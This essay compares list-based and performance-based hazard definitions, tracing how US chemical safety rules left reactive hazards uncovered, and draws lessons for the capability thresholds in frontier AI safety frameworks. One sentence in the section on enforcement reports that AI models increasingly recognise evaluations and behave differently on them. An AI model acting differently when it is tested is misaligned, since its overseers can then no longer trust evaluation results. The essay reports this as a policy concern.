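# List-based and performance-based hazard definitions in frontier AI safety frameworks

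## What it means to define a hazard by list or by performance

A safety rule can define the hazards it covers by list or by performance. A list-based definition covers only the hazards that the rule's drafters named. A company may know about other hazards and guard against them, but the rule gives it no reason to. A performance-based definition can also cover hazards the drafters did not name, because coverage depends on how dangerous a hazard is, judged by a measurement or by the harm it could do.

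When US regulators wrote chemical safety rules in the 1990s, they had to choose whether to define hazards by list or by performance. They relied mainly on lists, and for decades the rules did not cover many reactive hazards. A reactive hazard is the potential for an uncontrolled chemical reaction that releases dangerous heat, pressure or gas, as when chemicals decompose or mix. AI developers now face a similar choice in the policies they publish on severe risks from their most capable models.

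### Process safety rules and AI frameworks

Process safety rules deal with rare, large explosions, fires and toxic releases at sites that handle dangerous chemicals. The United States has two main ones. After a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, US regulators began to look for new ways to prevent such disasters (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003, *Management-Based Regulation*). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Process Safety Management (PSM) standard in 1992 to protect workers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with its Risk Management Program (RMP) rule to protect the public outside the site. Both require a company to identify what could go wrong in its chemical processes and to manage those processes accordingly.

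A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most advanced models. Developers began publishing these voluntarily in 2023. Much of their content consists of if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical example in which the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "if" part is a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Developers derive their thresholds from threat models, which describe how a model could lead to a particular harm. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such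 policies, nine of which used capability thresholds. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

Frontier AI safety frameworks change quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five large developers published or updated fuller frameworks as US and European compliance deadlines approached, though these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and independent audits. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

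### Three tests for what counts as a hazard

Let x be the thing in question, such as a substance or an ability of an AI model. A rule can decide whether it covers x in three ways:

- **List-based:** x ∈ L, where L is a list drawn up in advance.
- **Criterion-based:** f(x) ≥ t, where f is a measured property and t is a set value. Heat released per gram is an example of f.
- **Outcome-based:** x could cause harm of at least size S, whatever the route. More exactly, there is at least one credible route r for which H(x, r) ≥ S, where H is the harm that x would do by that route.

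"Performance-based" is the umbrella term for criterion-based and outcome-based definitions.

Suppose the manager of a block of flats wants to keep fire hazards out of a shared storage room. A list-based rule might ban petrol, bottled gas and fireworks. A criterion-based rule might ban any liquid with a flashpoint below 100 °F, the flashpoint being the lowest temperature at which a liquid's vapour will ignite from a flame. (The dangerous direction here is downward, so f would be the flashpoint with its sign reversed.) An outcome-based rule might ban anything that could start a fire able to spread beyond the room. Three residents then bring down three things:

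| Item | On the list? | Flashpoint below 100 °F? | Could start a fire that spreads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party popper | Yes, as a firework | No | No |
| A miniature bottle of vodka | No | Yes | No |
| A bag of rags soaked in linseed oil | No | No | Yes |

Each rule catches a different item, and only the outcome-based rule catches the oily rags, which could burn the building down. Linseed oil gives off heat as it reacts with oxygen. In a heap of rags the heat cannot escape, so the rags can catch fire without a spark. The flashpoint test misses them because it measures the wrong property; a test for self-heating would have caught them. But the outcome-based rule catches the rags only if somebody in the building knows what drying oils do. An outcome-based definition covers anything that could cause the harm, but the person applying it has to think of how the harm could happen.

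Real rules combine lists with performance criteria. An AI framework usually names a few risk domains, which is a list, and then sets a capability threshold within each, which works more like a performance criterion. The list still determines which hazards the framework covers, because a developer that looks only within its named domains sets no threshold for anything else.

### Scope and duty

All three tests concern a rule's scope (what it applies to), not its duty (what it then requires). The two are easy to confuse because people use words like "prescriptive" and "performance-based" for both.

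*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, uses a driving example that helps to separate a rule's scope from the duty it imposes. A legislature can forbid driving faster than 70 miles per hour on a motorway, or it can require people to "drive at a reasonable speed". The second rule leaves far more to the driver's judgment. Both rules could apply to the same drivers on the same roads, in which case they would differ only in the duty.

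The PSM standard is the reverse case, since it imposes a flexible duty within a narrow scope. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an employer to "identify, evaluate, and control the hazards involved in the process". The employer may choose a what-if exercise, a checklist, a fault tree, a hazard and operability study or any suitable equivalent, and the standard does not dictate how to design a reactor. The employer must also collect data on reactivity, thermal and chemical stability, and the hazardous effects of foreseeable accidental mixing, which is much the same information an engineer would need to find reactive hazards.

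But these duties apply only to covered processes. With some exceptions, the standard covers a process if

(x ∈ L and quantity ≥ q(x)) or (x is flammable and quantity ≥ 10,000 pounds),

where L is the list of chemicals in the standard's Appendix A, q(x) is the threshold quantity for each, and "flammable" means a Category 1 flammable gas or a liquid with a flashpoint below 100 °F. So the scope is a hybrid. Flammable liquids come in through a measured property, but there is no corresponding measurement for reactivity. A chemical that decomposes violently, is absent from the list and does not meet the flammability test is not a "highly hazardous chemical" under the standard. Unless the process is covered on account of some other chemical, a plant could handle it by the ton and owe no hazard analysis under this rule.

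According to Coglianese and Lazer, Congress used the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act to direct OSHA first to list toxic, flammable, reactive and explosive chemicals, and then to develop management practices for firms holding more than specified amounts of them.

### What regulatory theory calls these duties

Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a company's work where the government intervenes. Technology-based rules specify equipment or steps. Performance-based rules specify results, such as a maximum exposure to a chemical, and let the company choose how to achieve them. Management-based rules apply earlier, at the planning stage, and require the company to analyse its own risks and write its own procedures. The PSM standard is one of their main examples of a management-based rule.

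The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on safety rules for high-hazard industries, uses two distinctions instead. A rule can command means or ends, and it can address one contributor to a problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro). That gives four types:

- Micro-means: install a particular type of valve.
- Micro-ends: keep sulfur dioxide emissions below a certain level.
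- Macro-means: set up and run a safety management programme.
- Macro-ends: keep the workplace free from recognized hazards.

PSM is mostly macro-means, but people in the field often call such rules performance-based. *Comparison of Global PSM Regulations*, a Purdue student report by Temme, Patel and Shetye (2024), describes PSM as a blend of prescriptive and performance-based requirements. Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, who both worked on the 2018 report, reject the label in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) because management rules do not require a company to show any specified result, such as a lower risk of major accidents. They seem right about most of PSM, although the words "control the hazards" come close to a performance-based duty, an obligation to reach a safety result by whatever means the operator chooses. The dispute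 makes no difference for chemicals outside PSM's scope, because none of its requirements apply to them.

The macro-ends example is a general duty clause, a legal obligation to control serious hazards whether or not any list names them. US employers have had one alongside PSM, so unlisted reactive chemicals were still subject to some legal control. According to the National Academies, such a clause may still be weak protection against catastrophe because penalties tend to come after the harm. They may not deter a firm that believes an accident will not happen, or that knows bankruptcy limits what it can be made to pay.

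Coglianese and Lazer also set out when each type of duty suits a problem. Performance-based rules need results that the government can measure at reasonable cost. Technology-based rules need similar companies and a stable technology. The case for management-based rules is strongest when a problem suits neither of the other types. Frontier AI seems to be such a problem, because the catastrophes at issue are too rare to count and the technology changes within months. This may partly explain why AI frameworks read so much like safety management plans, but it has no bearing on whether their scope should be a list.

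### Two errors, and what each test costs

A scope definition can fail by missing a real hazard or by burdening a harmless activity. Lawyers call these failures under-inclusiveness and over-inclusiveness. If H is the set of serious hazards and C is the set the rule covers, the coverage gap is H ∖ C and the needless burdens are C ∖ H. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, points out that one definition can fail in both ways. A law that defines AI as systems able to achieve goals would cover game-playing programs that need no regulation but leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals.

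Drafters can usually reduce one error by increasing the other. If they lengthen L, or lower t or S, the rule will miss fewer hazards but burden more harmless cases. *From Principles to Rules* describes this as a choice between cautious regimes, which will include more systems, and permissive ones, which will include fewer. To reduce both errors together, drafters need a better-chosen measurement, as the linseed rags example suggests.

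The tests also differ in how much certainty they give. A plant manager can quickly check whether a chemical is on a list. Certainty matters legally as well as practically, since EU law requires that people be able to know their obligations precisely, and US courts can reject a statute so vague that people must guess at its meaning. A criterion is just as definite once somebody has taken the measurement, but AI capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so a developer cannot always know beforehand whether a capability-based rule will apply to a model. This is one reason to use the amount of computation used in training as a first filter, as the EU AI Act does with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. *From Principles to Rules* treats computation as only a proxy for capability, and capability as only a proxy for risk. A computation threshold also doesn't specify which hazards a developer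 must look for in the models it selects. Outcome-based definitions give the least certainty, because a company has to predict what might happen and hope that the regulator agrees.

Lists are generally the easiest definitions to enforce, followed by performance criteria and then outcome-based definitions. An inspector can compare a chemical inventory with a list. Checking a criterion means repeating a test, and the party being tested may have adapted to it, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. A similar problem arises with AI models themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they increasingly recognise some tasks as evaluations and behave differently on them. To enforce an outcome-based definition, a regulator must make a convincing case about an event that has not occurred.

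The definitions also differ in who must supply the expertise. The drafters of a list supply most of it in advance, and must do so again whenever new hazards appear. A criterion requires someone who knows which property to measure. Under an outcome-based definition, the company must search for routes to harm, and the regulator must know enough to notice a poor search. Noticing one may be especially hard for AI regulators. Early US nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology first, but *From Principles to Rules* notes that AI regulators have no such head start.

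These comparisons rest more on reasoning than on empirical findings. The *Summary Assessment* at the end of the National Academies' 2018 report says that claims about the merits of different regulatory designs are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking. Much of the literature is also about the duties that rules impose, so applying it to the scope of rules takes an extra step.

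The comparison with chemical regulation still needs to be tested and does not by itself prove anything about AI. One advantage of AI lists is that a developer can revise its own framework without waiting for a federal rulemaking. Several did so in 2025, adding sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment, and autonomous replication and adaptation. One disadvantage is that the standard tests for AI models fail to capture risks from new uses and novel tasks, whereas chemists could measure the heat of a decomposing substance long before regulators wrote their lists.

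## How reactive hazards fell outside the chemical lists

### How OSHA and the EPA built their lists

Before 1992 OSHA had no standard aimed at large chemical accidents. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), which announced the PSM standard, explained that the agency's rules on toxic substances dealt mainly with daily exposure and its rules on flammable liquids mainly with equipment. OSHA relied on the general duty clause for other process hazards. After Bhopal and a 1985 release in West Virginia that injured 135 people, OSHA ran a special inspection programme at chemical plants. The programme's final report warned that rules specifying equipment "tend to freeze technology" and recommended performance-oriented standards. That advice shaped the duties in the PSM standard but not its scope.

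OSHA proposed the standard in July 1990, four months before Congress ordered it to draw up a list. The list was probably not Congress's idea alone, since OSHA had invited comments on how to add up threshold quantities of covered chemicals two weeks before the order became law.

Most of what is known about how OSHA filled the list comes from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate. According to the CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), OSHA borrowed from existing lists: two state laws, a European directive, and NFPA 49, a set of hazard data from the National Fire Protection Association. The reactive chemicals came from NFPA 49. The association rated each substance from 0 to 4 for instability (until 1996 it called this "reactivity"), and OSHA took those that the 1975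 edition rated 3 or 4. So the reactive part of the list was

L_R = {x ∈ N : rating(x) ≥ 3},

where N is the set of chemicals in the 1975 edition. A criterion did go into the list, then, but OSHA applied it once, to a fixed set, and froze the result. A chemical could stay off because the association had rated it too low or because the association had never rated it.

The lists covered few substances. NFPA 49 covered 325, while the Chemical Abstracts Service kept data on more than 200,000 that appear in national and international regulations. OSHA's PSM list has 137 entries, six of which are duplicates under another name. Only 38 are listed as highly reactive, 25 with a rating of 3 and 13 with a rating of 4. The list was also out of date from the start, because it did not reflect the NFPA's 1991 revision of its chemicals and ratings. Nor did it reflect the NFPA's next revision in 1994.

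A bigger problem was that the association had designed the ratings for emergency responders, who need to know, for example, whether a drum in a burning warehouse might explode. Each rating describes how unstable a pure substance or product is under expected storage conditions. It does not cover reactions with other substances, except water. The ratings also depended heavily on the judgment of whoever assigned them, although the association added some measurable criteria from 1990 onwards. The committee responsible for the ratings told the CSB that they were not sufficient as the sole basis for a regulatory list.

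The EPA left reactivity out of its listing criteria, although Congress had told it to take reactivity into account along with toxicity, flammability and other factors. The agency had well-defined criteria for toxicity and flammability but concluded that it had "insufficient technical information" to develop any for reactive substances. Its 1994 list of 130 chemicals includes a few reactive ones, but only because they are also toxic or flammable. Yet the disaster that prompted both agencies' rules, the gas release at Bhopal, was caused by an uncontrolled reaction in a storage tank.

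### Why reactivity does not fit a list of substances

A liquid has much the same flashpoint wherever it is. Reactivity often depends on the situation. The CSB put this cautiously, calling it "not necessarily an intrinsic property" of a single substance. In the notation of the previous section, the measurement a regulator needs is not f(x) but something more like

f(x, y, T, c, q, z),

where x and y are the chemicals present, T is the temperature, c the concentration, q the quantity and z any impurities. A list with threshold quantities supplies x and q.

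Listing combinations of substances instead would be unworkable without some way to narrow them down. The 325 substances in NFPA 49 make 52,650 possible pairs, and 200,000 substances make about 20 billion. Nearly all of those pairs are presumably harmless or will never come into contact, but a regulator would have to identify the exceptions.

The other variables matter just as much. In 1999 a driver delivered sodium hydrosulfide to the Whitehall Leather Company in Michigan. A supervisor mistook the load for the material the night shift usually received and directed the driver to a tank of ferrous sulfate. The two solutions produced hydrogen sulfide gas, which killed the driver. Neither chemical was on the PSM list, and neither had an NFPA rating. In 1997, at a warehouse in West Helena, Arkansas, sacks of a pesticide stood too close to a hot pipe, and the heat made the pesticide decompose.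 The resulting explosion brought down a wall, which killed three firefighters.

Quantity matters because a large mass, like the heap of linseed rags, loses heat slowly through its surface. Many industrial reactions give off heat, and most reactions go faster as they get hotter. If a reaction produces heat faster than the vessel's cooling system removes it, the temperature rises and the reaction speeds up, producing heat even faster. Engineers call this a runaway reaction, and it can begin with ingredients that are stable in storage.

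Some reactive accidents involve no release of heat. At a BP Amoco plant in Georgia in 2001, waste plastic decomposed inside a tank, absorbing heat and producing gas. Hardened plastic had blocked the vents, trapping the gas, and the tank failed as workers tried to open it, killing three people.

### Napp Technologies, 1995

Napp Technologies was a pharmaceutical manufacturer in Lodi, New Jersey, that occasionally blended chemicals for other firms. In April 1995 it was mixing a powder for another company, Technic, which sold it for recovering gold from cyanide solutions. The joint EPA/OSHA investigation report lists the ingredients as 5,400 pounds of sodium hydrosulfite, 1,800 pounds of aluminium powder, 900 pounds of potassium carbonate and eight litres of benzaldehyde to control the smell. NFPA 49 rated the hydrosulfite 2 for reactivity and the aluminium 1, both below OSHA's cut-off of 3,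 so neither was on OSHA's list. NFPA had not rated the finished powder, but according to the CSB, Technic's own safety data sheet gave it a 3.

Both main ingredients react with water, and the combination is more dangerous than either alone. A little water makes sodium hydrosulfite decompose, which gives off heat, sulfur dioxide and more water, so the reaction keeps itself going. A laboratory study that the investigators cited found that adding less than 1% water lowered the temperature at which hydrosulfite begins to heat itself from about 111 °C to about 60 °C. The aluminium adds fuel, and in tests for the investigation it raised the heat released per gram about elevenfold. In those tests, 3.5 grams of the mixture without aluminium warmed by 34 °C, while half a gram with aluminium warmed by 486 °C.

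The blending should have taken less than an hour. It went on for most of a day:

- **April 20, 3:30 am.** Operators found moisture inside the blender and dried it.
- **5:00 am to midday.** They loaded the powders and mixed them dry.
- **2:30 pm.** They tried to spray in the benzaldehyde, but most of it ended up in a vacuum line. They had already found water in the feed tank and filter. They could not dry the last stretch of the feed line because it was inside the loaded blender.
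- **7:00 pm.** An employee smelled rotten eggs and assumed that the smell came from empty drums.
- **Midnight to 4:30 am.** The next shift tried to add the benzaldehyde twice more, running a high-speed mixing bar each time.
- **About 5:00 am.** The blender, which was not built for pressurised work, showed a pressure of five pounds per square inch. A supervisor saw a patch of powder about eight inches wide bubbling and smoking.
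- **6:15 am.** Staff evacuated the plant.
- **6:45 am.** A vice-president told the supervisor by telephone to empty the blender "ASAP".
- **7:47 am.** Workers had gone back in to unload it when the powder ignited and exploded.

Five employees died, and the fire destroyed most of the plant. The investigators thought water had most likely leaked through a worn water-cooled seal or come from the feed line, and that friction from the mixing bar might also have supplied heat. The blender's manufacturer said the machine was not designed for water-reactive substances.

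Napp knew that its ingredients reacted with water. Four managers had reviewed the job separately, relying mainly on data sheets, and the sheet for the finished powder described packages of up to one drum. Their reviews did not identify all the ways water could get in, how operators would recognise a reaction or how they should stop one. The accident history was also available, and the investigators' appendix lists more than twenty earlier fires, explosions and reactions involving sodium hydrosulfite, including an explosion in Wuxi, China, that killed six people four weeks before the accident at Napp.

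The gap in the list arguably mattered here. The PSM standard would have required a formal process hazard analysis and written procedures for emergency shutdown. The investigators noted that reviewing data sheets alone would not have met the standard. Napp might still have done the analysis badly, but no process safety rule required it to do one.

### Morton International, 1998

Three years later and a few miles away, a 2,000-gallon reactor exploded at Morton International's dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, and injured nine workers. The plant was making a yellow fuel dye from two raw materials. The data sheets gave the dye and both raw materials a reactivity rating of 0, though the CSB's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* concluded that the dye should have been rated 1. Either rating would have been too low to put the dye on OSHA's list.

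Neither raw material gives off heat alone at the process temperatures, but when mixed they begin to react at 38 °C, and the reaction becomes rapid at about 75 °C. If the mixture reaches about 195 °C, the dye starts to decompose, which releases more heat. The operating procedure called for 150 to 153 °C, which the operators controlled by hand with steam and cooling-water valves. On April 8, 1998, they probably started the batch too warm, left the steam on too long and turned on the cooling water too late. The reaction between the raw materials ran away and set off the decomposition of the dye.

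Morton had made this more likely two years earlier by moving the process from 1,000-gallon to 2,000-gallon vessels and enlarging the batches by 9%, which left about 10% less cooling surface per gallon of material. About a fifth of the batches before the change had overheated, and half of the first six after it did. Supervisors regarded high temperatures as a quality problem rather than a safety problem.

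The CSB did not find that the lack of PSM coverage had directly contributed to the Morton accident, although a union official quoted in EHS Today's *CSB Report Faults Morton Safety Practices* said the accident had revealed "a gaping loophole" in the PSM standard. Morton had voluntarily put the dye process under its own process safety programme, modelled largely on OSHA's. A team carried out a hazard analysis in 1995 and wrote "Not Applicable" beside the question of what would happen in a runaway reaction. Morton's researchers had described the decomposition in 1989, and the information was in the plant's files, but it had not reached the team.

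It did think that fuller guidance on reactive hazards would probably have helped the plant's staff. This criticism concerns what the PSM standard requires rather than what it covers. The standard does not explain how to screen for reactive hazards or how to design the cooling and pressure relief for a reaction that might run away.

### The CSB's study of 167 incidents

The Morton investigation led the CSB to study reactive accidents as a group. Its staff searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical literature and news accounts, for incidents between January 1980 and June 2001. They looked for sudden events in which an uncontrolled reaction had sharply raised temperature, pressure or gas output, and kept only those that had caused deaths, injuries, major damage, contamination or an evacuation. The study excluded transport, laboratories, mining, explosives manufacturing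 and ordinary combustion.

The CSB found 167 incidents, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. Nearly 50 affected the public outside the plant. It then checked the chemicals in each incident against the NFPA ratings:

| NFPA rating | Meaning | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Can readily detonate or explosively decompose at normal temperature and pressure | 3% |
| 3 | Can do the same, but needs a strong trigger or heating under confinement | 8% |
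| 2 | Readily undergoes violent change at high temperature and pressure | 20% |
| 1 | Normally stable, but can become unstable at high temperature and pressure | 11% |
| 0 | Normally stable, even in a fire | 21% |
| None | Not in the two NFPA publications that the CSB checked | 36% |

Only about 10% of the incidents involved chemicals rated 3 or higher, the cut-off OSHA had used, and nearly 60% involved chemicals rated 0 or not rated at all. Lowering the cut-off to 1 would therefore have covered fewer than half of the incidents.

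The two rules covered somewhat more of the incidents than the ratings suggest. The PSM standard covered the chemicals in 30% of the incidents and did not cover those in 50%. For the RMP rule, the figures were 20% and 60%. For each rule, the CSB could not classify the remaining 20%. More than half of the incidents involved chemicals outside both rules. Since so few incidents involved chemicals rated 3 or 4, most of the covered chemicals were presumably included because they were flammable or toxic.

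The types of reaction involved help explain the poor fit. Chemical incompatibility, in which substances react violently on contact, accounted for 36% of incidents, and runaway reactions for 35%. Materials sensitive to heat or impact, the hazards that the instability ratings describe best, accounted for only 10%. The CSB could not determine the type for the other 19%.

Reactors accounted for 25% of the incidents, although people in the industry tended to assume that most happened there. Storage equipment such as tanks and rail cars accounted for 22%, other process equipment such as mixers and dryers for another 22%, and drums for 10%. Waste, separation and transfer equipment made up 13%, and 8% were unknown. About 30% of the incidents took place outside chemical manufacturing, at sites that only stored, handled or used chemicals in bulk, so a rule aimed only at chemical manufacturers would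 not have covered them.

The CSB concluded that lists of chemicals were an inadequate way to decide which reactive hazards to regulate. This is well supported as a finding about scope, because the study shows a large gap in coverage that included fatal accidents.

### Did the list cause the harm?

It is harder to show that the gap caused the accidents. One difficulty is that the CSB had no comparison rate. Let I_u and I_c be the numbers of incidents involving uncovered and covered chemicals, and let N_u and N_c be the numbers of uncovered and covered processes in the country. Uncovered processes had accidents more often only if

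I_u / N_u > I_c / N_c.

The study found about 1.7 times as many accidents in uncovered processes as in covered ones (50/30), but it has no figure for the ratio of uncovered to covered processes. If there were equal numbers of each, uncovered processes had accidents 1.7 times as often. If there were ten uncovered processes for every covered one, covered processes had accidents six times as often. Even a higher accident rate in covered processes would not prove that the PSM standard had failed, because OSHA had deliberately picked dangerous chemicals.

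Another difficulty is that the CSB checked whether the PSM standard would cover the chemicals in all 167 incidents, including those from before the standard existed. Six of the 12 deadliest incidents, which account for 44 of the 67 deaths in that group, happened before the standard took effect in May 1992, so omissions from its list cannot have caused them. The worst of these, a 1990 explosion at ARCO Chemical in Texas, killed 17 people. The CSB's 2021 *Recommendation Status Change Summary* states that the standard did not cover 50% of the incidents, without mentioning that some happened before it existed. The CSB also classified chemicals rather than processes, so some plants that it counted as uncovered may have had duties under the standard because of another chemical in the same process.

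The CSB warned that its data could not support conclusions about accident rates or trends, because no agency systematically collected data on reactive incidents. OSHA's database contained 70% of the incidents in the CSB's sample but did not label any of them as reactive. The true number of incidents could be much higher.

If the PSM standard prevented accidents where it applied, leaving a chemical out made accidents with that chemical more likely. There is some evidence that the standard did prevent accidents. EHS Today's *Process Safety* (2001) cites a study by the insurance consultants J&H Marsh & McLennan, who found that large property losses in the industry fell sharply from 1992 to 1996 and thought that process safety programmes had "very likely contributed". This is weak evidence for the American rule, because it is a before-and-after comparison over five years and the consultants also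 credited programmes in other countries. An OSHA official told the magazine that inspectors would find "a whole lot of paper, but not a whole lot of implementation".

The Concept Sciences explosion shows that listing a chemical did not guarantee safety. Hydroxylamine, which semiconductor makers use for cleaning, was on the PSM list with a threshold of 2,500 pounds. On February 19, 1999, Concept Sciences was producing its first commercial batch at a new plant near Allentown, Pennsylvania, when the hydroxylamine in a tank exploded and killed five people, including one who worked for a neighbouring business.

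According to the CSB's *The Explosion at Concept Sciences* (2002), manufacturers sell hydroxylamine in water solutions of up to 50%. Concept Sciences' own data sheet warned of fire and explosion above about 70%. Its process still concentrated the liquid in one tank to 80–90%, and staff recorded 86% about an hour before the explosion. The company's one-page hazard analysis had recommended remote control, blowout walls and shielding, but the company installed none of them.

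OSHA cited the company for breaching the PSM standard, including by failing to analyze hazards adequately. The company agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty, according to EHS Today's *Concept Sciences, OSHA Reach Settlement Agreement*. But when prosecutors brought criminal charges against its president, a federal judge dismissed them because the standard was ambiguous about whether it covered the process. The tank had started with about 9,000 pounds of 30% solution, which contained some 2,700 pounds of hydroxylamine, and it held only several hundred pounds when it exploded. The case is an imperfect test of what listing achieves, because the company could argue that the rule didn't apply to it. It does show that a list can be less certain than it looks, since the standard set the threshold by weight even though hydroxylamine's danger depends on its concentration.

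The hazard at Concept Sciences, as in most of the incidents the CSB studied, was already documented. A standard reference book describes a violent explosion in 1948 near the end of a similar distillation. The CSB found that over 90% of the 167 incidents involved reactive hazards documented in literature available to the industry. OSHA's *CSB Study & Report*, a 2004 seminar slide on the agency's website, makes the stronger claim that the information necessary to prevent those incidents was publicly available. That is an overstatement, because a handbook can warn that hydrosulfite reacts with water but can't show that the seal on a particular plant's blender is worn.

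The CSB's data on causes are consistent with its literature search, but only 37 of the 167 incidents had any such data. More than 60% of those 37 involved poor identification or evaluation of hazards, and nearly half involved poor procedures for storing, handling or processing chemicals. Only one of the 37 involved a previously unknown reactive hazard. The companies the CSB surveyed generally did not use the software and reference works that could have helped them.

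The companies could have found the hazards and did not look, which can be read as a defence of the list. But the regulators could have found them too, and neither process safety rule required anyone to look for them at a company outside the list. Such a requirement would probably have prevented some of the accidents at most, since Morton and Concept Sciences both carried out hazard analyses and did them badly. These data do not show how many it would have prevented.

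The finding also limits the comparison with AI. Most of the hazards missing from the chemical lists were ones chemists already understood, so the lists are good evidence that known dangers can be left out for years, but much weaker evidence about dangers nobody has yet recognised.

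## Why the chemical lists were not extended

The Napp explosion drew attention to the gap in coverage of reactive hazards in April 1995, three years after the PSM standard took effect. Unions, accident investigators and the CSB have asked for changes ever since, but more than thirty years later, neither OSHA nor the EPA has extended its rule to cover these hazards in general.

### The first attempts

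After Napp, six labour unions petitioned OSHA for an emergency revision of the standard. In a follow-up letter, they asked OSHA to add chemicals with NFPA ratings of 1 and 2, reconsider whether the ratings were adequate, and align its list with the EPA's. According to the CSB, two trade groups, the Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute, wrote to OSHA in February 1996 to oppose any revision. They argued that the changes would greatly increase costs, many of them borne by small businesses, without substantial benefits. They had considered several other ways to regulate reactive chemicals and thought each would be technically difficult and expensive. OSHA did not make the emergency revision.

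In October 1997 the joint EPA/OSHA report on Napp recommended that both agencies review their lists and consider adding reactive substances, but neither list changed. OSHA considered adding fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate in the late 1990s, but the effort failed because of "resource constraints and other priorities".

On May 14, 2001, OSHA said in its regulatory agenda, the published list of rules it is working on, that it would reconsider reactive chemicals that year. On December 3 it dropped the subject. OSHA's head, John Henshaw, told the CSB the following May that the issue might return in a future agenda.

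The CSB made its own recommendations in 2002, after studying 167 incidents. It asked OSHA to do more than extend its list and to cover hazards that arise from combinations of chemicals and from process conditions, using objective criteria such as heat of reaction, accident history or the potential for catastrophe. It asked the EPA to provide similar coverage and to seek new powers from Congress if necessary.

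EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* reported that Henshaw preferred to publish guidance and rely on the general duty clause. CSB chair Carolyn Merritt objected publicly. In a letter quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals*, she praised OSHA's outreach but wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates that a revision of the standard is necessary". The trade magazine ISHN reported that the board was "disappointed" because OSHA had not said when it might decide. According to the union federation CtW (2016), the unions filed their petition again, "all to no avail".

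### From West Fertilizer to 2026

On April 17, 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at the West Fertilizer depot in Texas, killing 15 people and injuring more than 260. An executive order then gave OSHA 90 days to publish a request for information on modernising the PSM standard. The main steps since then appear in OSHA's *Process Safety Management (PSM); Stakeholder Meeting*, the notice for its 2022 consultation, and in the official timetable reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA’s progress in revising the PSM Standard*:

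- **December 9, 2013.** OSHA published the request for information.
- **June 2015 to August 2016.** OSHA consulted small businesses through a formal review panel and completed the panel's report. It then moved the project to its list of "long-term actions".
- **October 12, 2022.** OSHA held a stakeholder meeting and took comments until November 14.
- **September 2024.** OSHA's timetable gave this as the date for analysing the comments.

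OSHA moved the project back to long-term actions on September 4, 2025, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026) reports that the next year's agenda came out on July 3. The project is still a long-term action, which means OSHA expects to take no new step within 12 months, according to the law firm Orr & Reno. OSHA has not proposed a rule in the thirteen years since the request for information.

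In its comments for the 2022 consultation, the CSB (2022) called its request on reactive hazards its oldest open recommendation to OSHA. It listed 11 reactive accidents it had investigated since 2002, with 28 deaths and more than 564 injuries. These figures show that reactive accidents continued, but they do not show how many of these the PSM standard failed to cover. More than half of the deaths occurred at West Fertilizer. The CSB has since replaced the 2002 recommendation with one that cites newer test methods and databases, but it still asks for the same extension of scope in almost the same words.

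The EPA has been more active, though mostly on other matters. In August 2022 it proposed changes to the RMP rule in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2022). According to the CSB, the EPA also said it intended to review its list with reactive hazards in mind and would treat ammonium nitrate as a "priority chemical". The final version, *Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention* (2024), imposed stronger duties on facilities the rule already covered, requiring some to evaluate safer technologies and some with previous accidents to hire outside auditors. It did not extend the rule to reactive hazards.

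On February 24, 2026, the EPA proposed to withdraw or weaken many of the 2024 requirements. It estimated that the changes would save companies roughly $240 million a year. The CSB (2026) responded on May 5 that the proposal would be "a significant step backwards" and again asked the EPA to cover reactive hazards. It also asked what progress the EPA had made in reviewing its list.

### T2 Laboratories and Optima Belle

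On December 19, 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, killing four workers, injuring 32 people and destroying the plant. T2 was making a petrol additive. The first step, reacting sodium metal with an organic compound in a solvent, gives off heat. When the cooling failed, the reaction accelerated out of control, and at the higher temperature the sodium also began to react with the solvent.

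OSHA's list includes neither sodium nor T2's other main ingredients. The PSM standard may still have applied, because a process can also qualify through its flammable liquids. In 2014 the CSB cited T2 among the accidents that supported wider coverage of reactive hazards. The accident is better evidence of a problem with listing individual chemicals than of a failure to update the list. To cover such a process because of its reactive hazard, OSHA would have had to list sodium, which many plants use without this kind of danger, or find a way to describe the combination of ingredients.

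The evidence on coverage is clearer for Optima Belle, a company in Belle, West Virginia, that processed chemicals for other firms. On December 8, 2020, it was drying sodium dichloroisocyanurate dihydrate, a chlorine-based sanitising compound, for a manufacturer called Clearon. When heated, the compound can decompose in a reaction that speeds itself up. The dryer exploded and killed one worker, and fragments struck a methanol pipe, which caught fire. The accident caused an estimated $33 million in property damage. According to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, neither the PSM standard nor the RMP rule applied to the drying process, and Optima Belle had no process safety programme.

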